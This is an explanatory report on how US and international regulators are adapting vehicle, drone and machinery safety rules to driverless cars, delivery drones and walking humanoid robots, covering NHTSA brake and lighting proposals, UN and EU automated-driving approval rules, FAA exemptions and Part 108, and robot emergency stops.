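NHTSA researchers evaluated 81 standards to find those that an unconventional vehicle would struggle to meet, and published the last of four volumes in December 2025. The Department of Transportation's July 2026 agenda then listed eight rulemakings covering ten standards, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). NHTSA has said it also intends to update an eleventh standard, No. 101, which covers controls and displays.

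| Standard | Change for vehicles without manual controls | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No. 102, gear selection | No gear display | Proposed March 16 |
| Nos. 103 and 104, defrosting and wiping | Neither standard applies | Proposed March 16 |
| No. 110, tires | The tire label goes on the left side if there is no "driver's side" | Proposed April 1 |
| No. 135, brakes | No pedal, with new test methods | Proposed June 26 |
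| No. 108, lights | New equipment specifications, including cyan lights | Proposal announced October 23 |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Requirements for detecting test objects | Announced only |
| No. 126, stability control | Requirements that don't assume a steering wheel | Announced only |
| Nos. 201 and 208, crash protection | Relief from the sun visor requirement | Announced only |
| No. 101, controls and displays | Not yet specified | Announced only |

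NHTSA appears not to have finalized any of these changes by early December. The lighting proposal was open for comment until November 25, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels*. Until a final rule takes effect, a company has to meet the existing standard, obtain an exemption or, like Tesla, defend its interpretation of that standard in an audit.

The 2022 rule took two years to go from proposal to final text. At that pace, the brake change would arrive in mid-2028. The new proposals are much shorter, and NHTSA wants to finish sooner, but the changes would not apply immediately after a final rule. If the agency had issued the wiper change on December 5, 2026, it would have applied only to vehicles built from June 2027.

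Some changes delete a requirement because the hazard disappears with the driver. For example, when software selects the gear, there is no driver to misread the gear display. Others rewrite a requirement because the hazard remains but the existing way of addressing it assumes a human driver. NHTSA would keep the rest of each standard, except for Nos. 103 and 104, which would not apply to these vehicles.

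Deleting a requirement is simplest when it served only the driver. The wiper rule nearly fits that description, but passengers also look through the windshield to see whether it is safe to get out. NHTSA wrote that it would expect manufacturers to provide for a safe exit, either with a view of the outside or by other means, such as sensors that warn departing passengers of hazards. The agency set no test for this, so it could enforce the expectation only by finding a defect.

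The planned change to Standard No. 111 is the most ambitious of the rewrites. Testers now place cylinders about as tall as a toddler behind a car and check that they appear in the rearview image. For vehicles that have no driver to look at an image, the agenda, as quoted by Sidley, lists planned "functional requirements pertaining to detection of the test cylinders." In the Nuro decision, NHTSA declined to examine whether the software would react to an object behind the vehicle. A detection requirement would partly fill that gap by testing what the software detects, but it wouldn't require the vehicle to stop.

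Stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. In the current test, a machine turns the steering wheel in a set pattern that would make a car without stability control spin. Engineers could send the same pattern to the front wheels electronically, but a good automated driving system may block such sharp steering, so they would have to bypass the software that normally prevents the skid.

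The lighting proposal would add cyan lights to show other road users that software is driving. This matters to pedestrians, who can no longer look for a driver's face. In *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, Carter (2026) saw the package as a favor to Tesla. Tesla would benefit, but so would Zoox, whose robotaxi also has no steering wheel.

NHTSA maintains that a vehicle with manual driving controls must meet every existing requirement, even if it also has an automated driving system. Ford's abandoned vehicle, which had controls that only trained staff could use, would therefore gain nothing from the changes proposed so far. NHTSA's position makes sense because a person driving in the rain needs wipers, but it also favors companies that remove the controls over those that keep them for emergencies.

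### The brake standard, before and after

No. 135 shows all of this in one place, because it mixes a physical limit with a description of a person pressing a pedal.

In the current test, a driver may press the brake pedal with no more than 500 newtons of force, which ensures that an ordinary person is strong enough to stop the car. The test for fade, the loss of grip as brakes heat up, also uses pedal force as a benchmark.

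A car with hot brakes has to pass two limits. It must stop from 100 km/h within 89 meters, and it must achieve at least 60 percent of the deceleration it managed with cold brakes. Take a car that stops in 45 meters when cold. The standard's formula counts 10 meters of any stop from that speed as the time the brakes take to act, which leaves 35 meters of braking. At 60 percent of the deceleration, the braking takes 35 / 0.6 ≈ 58 meters, so the hot limit is

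10 + 58 = 68 meters

For a car with good brakes, the relative limit is therefore much stricter than the absolute one. According to NHTSA, GM pointed out in the 1990s that the comparison is valid only if the tester presses the pedal no harder when the brakes are hot than when they are cold. Otherwise, the extra force could hide the fade.

Sidley and Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written by another law firm, describe what NHTSA would put in place of the pedal:

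| Subject | Current standard | Proposal for vehicles without manual controls | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake control | A pedal | An on-board part, such as an actuator, that turns an electronic command into mechanical force | Translated |
| Start of the stopping distance | Force reaches the control | The system transmits the braking command | Translated |
| Input during tests | Limits on pedal force | Whatever input the manufacturer specifies | Translated |
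| Brake warning light | In the driver's view | Visible from every seat | Translated |
| Light showing that the parking brake is on | Required | Not required | Deleted |
| Parking brake control | By hand or foot | On-board system | Translated |
| Stop from 100 km/h, cold | 70 meters | 70 meters | Kept |
| Stop from 100 km/h, hot | 89 meters | 89 meters | Kept |
| Parking brake on a 20 percent slope | Holds for 5 minutes | Holds for 5 minutes | Kept |

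NHTSA would also let any light vehicle, with or without a driver, use a parking brake that doesn't rely on friction, such as a mechanical lock in the drivetrain. The brake would still have to stay engaged by purely mechanical means, so that the vehicle doesn't roll away when it loses power.

The new starting point for measuring stopping distance seems fair. The test has never counted a human driver's reaction time, and it would not count the time the software takes to decide to brake. It would still count any lag between the command and the brakes, which adds almost three meters per tenth of a second at 100 km/h.

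The brake-test input is harder to translate. An automated car may command a rate of deceleration, an amount of torque or a position for the actuator. Engineers have no agreed equivalent of a human panic stop, according to Shete's *How NHTSA's FMVSS 135 proposal redefines brake validation* (2026), in the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International. NHTSA would let each manufacturer choose the input, which suits different designs, but a company could specify a test input that its software never sends on the road. The car would then pass because of braking that its passengers never get. The final rule could close this gap by requiring the test input to match the strongest command the software uses in an emergency.

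Software that aims for a set deceleration also complicates hot-brake tests, because it automatically raises the pressure as the brakes fade, which GM wanted to stop human testers from doing. The proposal doesn't settle whether testers should switch this compensation off. Leaving it on tests the car as it drives on the road but hides how close the brakes are to their limit, while switching it off reveals the fade but puts the car in a condition it would never be in on the road. It would be simplest to leave it on for the 89-meter limit, where the result matters, and off for the 60 percent limit, which is there to measure fade.

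Rewriting a standard can keep a required part but lose its purpose, as the brake warning light shows. A driver who sees the light can slow down and pull over. Passengers in a robotaxi can't, though NHTSA reasoned that they need the information to decide whether to use the vehicle. The agency also invited comment on alternatives such as phone notifications. Since the software and the fleet's operator can act on a brake fault, a rule that kept the light's purpose would specify what the car must do when it detects one.

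### The objection from state officials

AAMVA (2026), the association of state motor vehicle agencies, urged NHTSA not to go ahead yet, arguing that police and firefighters rely on manual controls to handle vehicles in an emergency. It said NHTSA should first establish how passengers will be able to stop a car that has no brake pedal. NHTSA had expressly taken no position on that question. It planned to use its authority over defects for now and address the issue later in a standard for automated driving.

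Supporters of the change can reply that a working pedal within a passenger's reach is dangerous, as Ford argued about the controls in its own vehicle.

AAMVA is right about the passenger's stop control, which NHTSA could define without waiting for a whole driving standard. Trains and elevators have long had emergency stops, and a request to pull over safely is different from a brake pedal. AAMVA's case for keeping manual brakes is weaker. No federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel, so a firefighter might be able to hold a robotaxi still with the pedal but not drive it out of the way. Responders need a way to immobilize the car, release the parking brake and move it. The old rule helped them by accident, since NHTSA wrote it for drivers. The new text could include those functions directly.

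### Why a driving standard is hard to write

Even a perfect rewrite of No. 135 would test only whether the car can stop. NHTSA acknowledged that its proposal doesn't cover "whether the vehicle's brakes are actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario". The other revisions, with the possible exception of No. 111, don't test driving decisions either, so how the vehicle drives needs a separate standard.

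NHTSA began a rulemaking in March 2026 that it expects to produce one or more new Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. According to Sidley's account of the July agenda, the agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies", things an automated vehicle must be able to do, and an objective, practicable and repeatable test for each. It would also choose measures to predict and track the safety associated with each competency. The work was still at the pre-rule stage, with no proposal pending. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) linked the effort to mishaps on the road.

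The main legal constraint is that standards must be written in objective terms. In a 1972 case that Chrysler brought over crash-test dummies, a federal appeals court explained that repeating a test under identical conditions must give identical results, and that whether a vehicle passes must depend on instrument readings rather than opinions. The requirement protects manufacturers, who certify their own vehicles and face recalls and fines if the government disagrees. For example, they can't reasonably certify that a car drives "considerately" near a school.

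Regulators could write an objective test of driving. For example, a dummy pedestrian could step out from behind a parked van when the car is 30 meters away and traveling at 40 km/h, and the car would pass if it didn't touch the dummy. NHTSA has already done something like this for a narrower task, automatic emergency braking, which Standard No. 127 requires on light vehicles. The agency now plans to change the standard's first compliance date and its tests.

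Passing a track test is weaker evidence of safety for driving software than for brakes. A car that stops within 70 meters on a test track will stop in about the same distance on a similar dry road, but software that avoids a dummy beside a white van may still fail to avoid a child beside a hedge. Manufacturers must also know the test in advance, so they can tune their software to it.

Driving software also doesn't behave the same way every time. If it hits the dummy in one run out of ten, it has a 59 percent chance of passing five runs in a row (0.9⁵). To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in a hundred runs, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. Testing 100 scenarios this way would take about 30,000 runs. One failure in a hundred would still be far too many for something as common as a pedestrian crossing the road.

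The brake standard requires only one good stop in six attempts because it measures what a vehicle is capable of. Under the same rule, software that hit the dummy five times out of six would pass the pedestrian test.

A practical driving standard is therefore likely to exclude software that can't handle basic situations, without showing that a car is as safe as a human driver. That would still be useful, because no federal standard now excludes such software. But it would do little to control later updates, since a standard governs a vehicle when it is built and first sold. NHTSA would have to handle a bad update mainly as a defect.

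NHTSA is funding a consortium called A2SCEND, run with SAE's Industry Technologies Consortia, part of the standards organization SAE, to gather data for the new standards. Its budget of $5 million over three years is small for the task of defining competent driving. If the three years began with the July 2026 announcement, they will end in mid-2029, but Morrison expects the first standards by January 2029. NHTSA could use early results, but Sidley doubted that the agency would finish under the current administration.

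Another obstacle is the administration's own Executive Order 14192, which tells agencies to identify at least ten regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new one's costs. The agenda classes the changes to the driver-based rules as deregulatory, so, as Sidley noted, they may help make room for new regulations. NHTSA might end up removing wiper and pedal requirements to make room for a driving standard.

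### The voluntary program NHTSA dropped

NHTSA withdrew AV STEP on the day it proposed the brake change. It had proposed the voluntary program in January 2025 as a way to review automated driving without pass-or-fail tests. Companies would have reported on their operations, disclosed information to the public and had independent assessors examine their work. In return, they could have received exemptions from the standards.

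According to Crowell & Moring, NHTSA concluded that few companies would take part in the program. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' group, thought the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, wanted the program to be mandatory because it thought unproven technology shouldn't operate on unpredictable public roads.

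Both criticisms arise because the program was voluntary. A company that keeps the steering wheel in its vehicles can already deploy its software without federal review, so it would have gained little by volunteering for a review. Making the program mandatory would have answered the safety objection, but NHTSA would have had to find the legal authority to do so. Now that the program has been withdrawn, NHTSA has to rely on exemption conditions, crash reports and its power over defects until a driving standard exists.

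### The UN regulations of June 2026

Governments elsewhere regulated the driving itself. On June 24, 2026, a UN Economic Commission for Europe forum whose vehicle rules are used well beyond Europe adopted two regulations on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

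The two texts cover mostly the same topics but belong to different treaties. The UN Regulation is for countries that use type approval and recognize one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is also open to countries outside that system, such as the United States and China. By voting for the GTR, the United States became obliged to put the text through its own rulemaking process, but it doesn't have to adopt the text.

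ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) said the rules would enter into force in late July. That seems early for the UN Regulation. Its treaty gives countries six months to object, so early 2027 is more likely.

The rules put four main duties on the manufacturer, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes:

- Run a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and controlling changes to the software.
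- Test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- Write a safety case showing that the system can do all the driving safely.
- Monitor the vehicles after deployment and report on their safety.

Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi that may come upon a fire. The company should list smoke as a hazard in its management system and make someone responsible for it. Its engineers might simulate thousands of smoky scenes, then check a few on a track to show that the simulation is realistic. In the safety case, they would claim that the car keeps out of dense smoke and support the claim with the test results and an explanation of why those scenes are representative. Authorities would review the reasoning as well as the test results. If a car drove into smoke anyway, the company would have to revise both the safety case and the software.

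Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also noted that the draft set no single performance number.

The obvious weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer writes the argument and chooses much of the evidence. Two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same file, and a company could apply to the more lenient one, since other countries would have to accept that authority's approval. A long and persuasive safety case can also be wrong, and outsiders have little chance of finding the mistake because the file usually contains trade secrets.

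Supporters can answer that a fixed list of tests has a worse blind spot, because the company never has to explain what the tests missed. Monitoring then checks the company's argument against what happens on the road. The forum's experts have also drafted guidance with explanations and examples, which should reduce differences between authorities. But the FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as motorsport, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating the rules as definitive validation of the technology.

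The United States can't simply copy this approach into an FMVSS. A federal standard sets a minimum for vehicle performance, while a safety management system belongs to a company. An official's judgment that a safety case is convincing also isn't an objective measurement. Under self-certification, nobody in government would have to read the safety case before the cars went on sale. NHTSA asked for comments on how the draft GTR might relate to its own future standards, and the testing parts look easiest to adopt. A requirement to submit and update a safety case would probably be more legally secure if Congress wrote it into law.

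The UN bodies have also been adapting their older rules to vehicles without controls, and have moved faster than NHTSA. By June 2026 their expert groups had submitted 92 amendment proposals across 88 regulations. They were still working on crash protection for a new vehicle category and on marker lamps for automated driving, and thought urban shuttles and delivery robots might eventually need separate categories. Countries that apply the UN rules therefore get a regulation on automated driving at about the same time as relief from the requirements for driver's equipment, while American companies may get that relief years before a regulation on driving.

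### Approval in the European Union

The European Union had its own approval procedure before the UN acted. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022, a manufacturer applies to the approval authority of a member state. The authority audits the company's safety management, examines its safety analysis, and has the vehicle tested on tracks and public roads. An approval is valid throughout the EU, but national and local authorities decide where the vehicles may operate. The manufacturer must report on safety after deployment.

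The regulation also offers a number, as an indication rather than a limit: 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours. At an average of 25 mph, that is

10⁻⁷ / 25 = 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles

about a third of the US average for all driving. A manufacturer can't prove this by driving before approval. It would need roughly 30 million hours without a death to be 95 percent confident. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running 2,000 hours a year, would take ten years to accumulate them. The number is useful mainly as a target for the safety analysis, which has to estimate the risk from simulations and less serious events.

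The 2022 procedure covered only small series, which for passenger cars meant at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. An American exemption allows each manufacturer 2,500 a year. The Commission said in March 2025 that it intended to allow unlimited numbers in stages, starting with automated parking, so the limit may already have changed for some uses.

Manufacturers complain that both the European and American limits allow too few cars to recover the cost of development. The usual reply is that a small fleet limits the harm if the authority has misjudged the evidence. That reply is stronger in Europe, where the limit applies because the technology is new and covers automated cars with or without a steering wheel. The American limit doesn't apply to cars that keep their controls.

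## Delivery drones: from case-by-case exemptions to a general rule

Drones have no equivalent of the 2,500-a-year limit on exempted cars. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft, pilots and airspace, exempted thousands of drone operators and then wrote a general rule for the simplest flights in 2016. That was ten years before NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement. The FAA has since begun the same process for drones that fly out of their operator's sight, as most delivery drones must. By early December 2026 it had proposed a second general rule but had not issued it.

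### Rules for an aircraft with a pilot aboard

Some aviation rules were written for aircraft with a person in the cockpit, and others for aircraft whose design the FAA had approved. FAA's *Exemption No. 11210* (2015), a letter to Amazon, concerns four sections of the rules, on pilots, altitude, altimeters and fuel. Commercial delivery needed relief from many more rules. FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023), issued to UPS's drone subsidiary, UPS Flight Forward, covers parts of 26 sections.

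| Rule | Purpose | Why a delivery drone doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the flight manual aboard | Let the pilot consult it in flight | Nobody aboard can read it |
| Hold an airworthiness certificate | Show that the design and the aircraft are safe | The process suits larger aircraft that carry people |
| Fly at least 500 feet up, or 1,000 feet above obstacles over towns | Protect people below | Drones fly low to stay clear of airplanes |
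| Carry fuel for 30 extra minutes by day (20 for a helicopter) | Keep the aircraft from running out before it can land | A drone's battery may not last 30 minutes in total |
| Hold more than a private pilot's certificate to fly for pay | Set a higher standard for commercial flying | The drone carries no passengers |

The lack of people aboard a drone is a weaker reason to waive the altitude rule than any other rule, because the altitude rule protects people on the ground. The FAA had to replace it with other protections, such as limits on weight and routes.

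Congress told the FAA in 2012 to bring drones into the national airspace. Until the agency had written rules, section 333 of that year's law let the Secretary of Transportation decide which drones could fly safely without an airworthiness certificate, considering their size, weight and speed, and whether they stayed within the operator's sight. In 2018 Congress replaced section 333 with 49 U.S.C. 44807, which also covers flights beyond the operator's sight.

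The FAA can grant relief from the other rules under its ordinary exemption power. An applicant must show that the exemption would serve the public interest and that it would either not adversely affect safety or be at least as safe as the rule. Amazon's *Petition for Exemption Under 49 U.S.C. § 44807* (2019) requested both kinds of relief.

### Thousands of exemptions, then Part 107

The FAA granted its first six section 333 exemptions for commercial drone use in September 2014, to film and video companies. The total passed 1,000 in August 2015 and 5,000 by mid-2016.

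The FAA could work that fast because the petitions were much alike. From April 2015 it issued "summary grants" to applicants whose plans resembled ones it had already approved. The conditions became standard too. Amazon's exemption for outdoor testing, granted that month, had 28 conditions over nine pages, according to Tobe (2015), in *Amazon Prime Air gets an updated FAA exemption*. The company had to fly at or below 400 feet, no faster than 100 mph, and within sight of the pilot. Operators also had to tell the FAA within 24 hours about accidents and flights that strayed outside the approved area.

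The FAA then put most of these limits into a rule, Part 107, which took effect in August 2016. It covers drones under 55 pounds that stay within the operator's sight, generally below 400 feet and no faster than 100 mph. A company that obeys it needs neither an exemption nor an airworthiness certificate.

Part 107's main change was to create a remote pilot certificate, which a newcomer can get by passing a written test. The FAA had previously concluded that section 333 did not let it waive the requirement for a pilot's certificate, so a roof inspector with a two-pound drone needed a license to fly crewed aircraft.

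The FAA may have learned less from the exemptions in writing the general rule than the sequence suggests. It published the Part 107 proposal in February 2015, when it had granted only a few dozen exemptions, so most of the 5,000 came too late to shape the proposal. The exemptions let businesses fly legally while the FAA finished the rule, and they showed that the agency was repeatedly approving much the same flight.

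Part 107 lets the FAA waive specific provisions, including the requirement to keep the drone in sight. The agency amended the rule in 2021 to allow some flights over people.

### What UPS had to show

Part 107 waivers don't cover delivering other people's goods for pay beyond the operator's sight. FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* says the only way for small drones to do this is through the certification process for charter airlines and air taxis, with exemptions from the requirements that don't fit. The process has five phases and includes an environmental assessment. The FAA has completed more than 20 of these assessments, and all of them found no significant impact. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, received the first certificate in April 2019, and by April 2025 only seven companies had one.

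UPS's 2023 exemption amended one the company already held. UPS wanted to move its pilots from the launch sites to a control room in Kentucky, from which they would fly drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. On some routes, it also wanted to use a ground radar instead of observers to watch the sky for other aircraft.

The drone, a four-rotor Matternet M2, follows a route that the crew can't alter. If it leaves the permitted area or malfunctions badly, it releases a parachute powered by a separate battery. If it loses its connection for a set time, it flies to a prepared landing spot. The pilot can only make it hold, reverse, resume or land, but the FAA still required the pilot to have a pilot's certificate and a medical certificate.

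The risk assessment covered people on the ground and nearby aircraft separately. To reduce the risk on the ground, UPS planned routes that limited flight over people and moving vehicles and had emergency landing sites along the way. To reduce the risk of collisions in the air, the existing exemption required enough observers to watch at least two miles around the drone in every direction. An airplane flying straight at the drone at 120 knots covers two miles in about 52 seconds. UPS defined a safe distance as 2,000 feet horizontally or 250 feet vertically, and the plane would come within 2,000 feet after about 42 seconds. In that time, the observer had to spot the plane and warn the drone's pilot, who then had to move the drone.

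UPS first checked that the radar tracked aircraft accurately enough to meet an industry standard, then that pilots could use the display, and finally that their maneuvers kept the drone clear of other aircraft. The display shows an approaching aircraft in yellow when it enters the warning area and in red when it is on course to come too close, at which point the pilot has to act. UPS said the system was at least as safe as an observer. The FAA asked for more information on the risk assessment and the test results in June 2023, received it in July, and granted the request in September, 177 days after UPS applied.

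UPS also cited more than 10,000 completed flights. Even if none of them hit another aircraft, that record shows with 95 percent confidence only that the collision risk is below about 1 in 3,300 per flight. At that risk, Amazon, which now makes nearly 6,000 flights a day, would have almost two midair collisions daily. The radar tests are therefore stronger evidence than the flight record.

### Two Amazon drones and one crane

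On October 1, 2025, two Amazon drones operating under Exemption 18601E flew into the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt, but a battery caught fire.

The accident exposed a gap in Amazon's procedures. Its ground crews scanned the area from rooftops each morning and again around midday. According to National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025), the crew finished its morning scan at about 6:58 and saw nothing in the way. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. Its tip was about 197 feet up, and Amazon had planned the route at about 200 feet. Builders generally have to notify the FAA only of structures taller than 200 feet, so the crane may not have appeared in any official notice either.

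The second collision is harder to excuse. The first drone's data stopped at 9:49:03. The flight times in *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025) show that the second drone left Amazon's site more than seven minutes later, at 9:56:25, and took much the same route. A rule that grounds nearby drones when one disappears unexpectedly would have prevented that crash without better sensors.

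The FAA and the NTSB both opened investigations. Amazon paused its Arizona flights the day after the crashes and planned to resume them the day after that, having completed its own review (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The FAA appears not to have suspended the exemption. In November 2026, federal regulators were still investigating the crane collisions, along with collisions in Texas with an internet cable and an apartment building, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026).

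That month another Amazon drone hit a fiber-optic cable in Michigan after a delivery, got tangled in power lines and came down on a garage. The FAA opened an investigation of that crash too.

These accidents involved a different danger from the one the FAA's approvals emphasized. Before the agency let Amazon fly beyond its pilots' sight in 2024, the company showed inspectors how the drone behaved around airplanes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon, according to The Robot Report. Thin cables are harder to detect than a balloon and much more common where people live.

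### The proposed Part 108

The FAA published its proposed rule for flights beyond the operator's sight on August 7, 2025. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls it a shift from a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions". Lower-risk operators would need a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly. Operators with larger fleets, or with heavier or faster drones, would need a certificate and a closer review. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists the main terms, and the table compares them with the existing regimes.

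| Subject | Part 107 | UPS's 2023 exemption | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Under 55 pounds | One model | Up to 1,320 pounds, including its load |
| Evidence that the design is safe | No certificate | FAA's own assessment | Manufacturer's tests against industry standards |
| Person in charge | Certified remote pilot | Certified remote pilot with a medical certificate | Supervisor and flight coordinator, with no pilot's certificate |
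| Avoiding other aircraft | By eye | Observers, or radar and a pilot | Automatic, for aircraft that broadcast their position |
| People below | Flights over people restricted | Routes planned to limit such flights | Five levels of restriction, by population density |
| Approval of the area | Not needed in uncontrolled airspace | Required | Required |

The proposal would require operators to report unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, and any flight that caused more than $500 in property damage. The crane collisions would probably have to be reported. The automatic avoidance described in the fact sheet concerns other aircraft. For cranes, the proposal relies on the operator's general duty to identify and reduce hazards along the route, which Amazon's rooftop scans were an attempt to do.

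The proposal's most disputed provision would in some circumstances require a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to yield to a delivery drone. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and those flying over the most densely populated areas. Pilots have a strong objection, since a small drone is hard to see from a moving cockpit and a plane at 120 knots covers 2,000 feet in about ten seconds. UPS's exemption instead required the drone's operator to stay clear of all other aircraft, and the radar was meant to detect them whether or not they were broadcasting.

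The proposal drew more than a million comments, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period on these provisions. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, a later report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found gaps in the agency's plans to prevent collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. The final text has been under White House review since July 10. The law requires the FAA to issue the rule by December 7, 2026, but the agency published the proposal almost 11 months late.

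### What carried over from the exemptions

The FAA's main stated reasons for the proposal include Congress's instructions and the need for a "predictable and clear pathway" for routine flights. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) also includes findings under Section 44807, so the power the agency had used to approve drones one at a time is now part of the legal basis for a proposed general rule.

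The FAA also used data from exempted flights to develop the rule, according to FLYING's *FAA Eyes Beyond Visual Line of Sight Approvals for 4 More Firms*, which reported on applications from UPS, the delivery company Zipline and two other firms. Exempted operators have to give the FAA a plan of their area, assessments of their communications and the risk on the ground, and a strategy for avoiding collisions. Part 108 includes general duties on all four subjects. UPS also volunteered a safety management system, which the proposal would require from every certificated operator.

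The proposal covers aircraft much heavier than those flown under the exemptions. Amazon's drone carries packages of up to five pounds, and its record provides little evidence of what happens when a 1,320-pound aircraft loses power over a suburb. The FAA would set stricter requirements for operators as weight and population density rise, which seems sensible, but it would rely more on judgment than on evidence from the exempted flights.

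### Why cars are harder

Delivery drones carry no people, and Part 108 would not allow them to, so the FAA can focus on the safety of people on the ground and in other aircraft. NHTSA could do the same with Nuro's vehicle, which also carries no people, but not with Zoox's, which carries passengers.

The FAA also has an easier place to start than NHTSA, because drones can be much lighter than robotaxis. A 55-pound drone at 100 mph has about a third of the kinetic energy of Nuro's empty R2X at 25 mph, so a mistake in Part 107 would usually do limited damage. The advantage shrinks under Part 108, because a 1,320-pound drone at 100 mph would have more than eight times the R2X's energy.

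The FAA writes the rules for the aircraft, the operator and the airspace, so it can make up for a weakness in one by tightening another. For example, it can approve a drone partly by separating it from other traffic, with a 400-foot ceiling, limits on flying near airports and right-of-way rules. NHTSA can restrict an exempted car's routes, but states license drivers and set the rules of the road, and a robotaxi has to share the street with pedestrians and cyclists.

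## Walking robots and the emergency-stop rule

A delivery drone can come down under a parachute if it malfunctions, and a robotaxi can pull over to the curb. A walking robot has no equally simple way to stop. The usual way to stop a machine safely is to cut its power, but a robot that balances on two legs falls over without it.

International machinery standards sort stops into three categories. A Category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A Category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest, then cuts the power. A Category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has stopped. An emergency stop has to be Category 0 or Category 1.

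That rule suits a robot arm bolted to a factory floor. When the power is cut, brakes hold the arm in place without electricity or software. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call such machines "fail-passive". Engineers can also calculate how reliable the stop is. In a reference design from Siemens, where the researchers work, two heavy-duty switches cut the power, and the calculated rate of dangerous failures is about 1.5 per billion hours. Nobody has established a comparable figure for the software that keeps a humanoid upright.

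### What happens when the power goes

A standing humanoid stays up because its software constantly makes small corrections at the ankles, knees and hips. Walking is less stable. At each step the robot's weight moves ahead of the foot on the ground, so for a moment the robot is falling, and it catches itself by putting the other foot down in the right place. If the robot loses power at that moment, its joints stop supporting its body, it can't take the next step, and it usually falls in the direction it was moving.

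A rigid pole of height L that tips over from upright lands with its top moving at √(3gL). For a robot 1.4 meters tall, that is

√(3 × 9.8 × 1.4) ≈ 6.4 m/s

or about 14 mph. A limp robot folds at the knees and probably lands more slowly, but it can still hit anyone within about its own height.

People near a falling robot would have little time to move. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, trained a program to recognize falls that a robot can no longer prevent, and it recognized them on average 0.41 seconds before impact. Even someone who reacted instantly and walked away at 1.6 m/s would cover only 0.66 meters in that time.

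The alternative is to stop with the motors on. According to Ding and colleagues, a robot with both feet on the ground can do this quickly, but a robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step first. Stopping too abruptly can make the robot fall.

The researchers tentatively compare the resulting standing halt to a Category 1 stop. The halt looks closer to Category 2, which the rule excludes, because the robot needs power and working software to stay standing. If nobody comes, its battery eventually runs down and it falls anyway. A robot could satisfy Category 1 by stopping, then kneeling or sitting down, and then switching itself off. That seems the most promising way to meet the existing rule without an exemption, though the robot would keep moving for longer after someone pressed the button.

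Whether a stop succeeds depends on what the robot is doing when the command arrives. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a program to estimate, moment by moment, the chance that the robot could reach a stable standing pose without falling or hitting anything. The program can also order a stop early, before the robot reaches a position where it can't stop safely. They borrow the idea of a minimal risk condition from cars, but a standing humanoid, unlike a parked car, has to keep balancing.

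### How often a powered stop works

The largest test so far was in simulation. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) started a simulated Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, from 179,650 moments in recorded human movements and told it to stop. It succeeded 96.4 percent of the time. The rate stayed above 94 percent at speeds below 2 m/s and fell between 2 and 3 m/s. The recordings cover many kinds of whole-body movement, so the test was probably harder than warehouse work, but an emergency stop that failed about once in 28 tries would be unacceptable on any other machine.

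On a real G1, the team triggered a stop 30 times near the riskiest moment of each of five movements. The robot fell in 5 of 90 trials of the three easiest movements and in 28 of 30 trials of the hardest. The team had not recorded the robot's position, so it inferred the falls from the output of the same programs that predict whether a stop will work, which is weaker evidence than video.

Those programs decide whether the robot should try to stop or give up and fall. In a separate set of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 failed when the robot always tried. The programs wrongly approved only 31 of these 797. But they also refused 1,491 stops that would have succeeded, and after a refusal the robot switches to a damping mode, in which its joints resist movement but don't hold it up. The total number of falls therefore rises to

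797 + 1,491 = 2,288

or nearly three times as many. This trade is worthwhile only if the deliberate falls are much gentler. In Meng and colleagues' simulations, the highest force in a fall averaged about 4,000 newtons when the robot kept trying to walk and 3,100 in damping mode. A trained protective fall reduced it to 1,300. Going by those figures, damping mode is not nearly gentle enough to make up for the extra falls. Long and colleagues call it a basic fall policy that a better one could replace, and they can also set the programs to refuse fewer stops.

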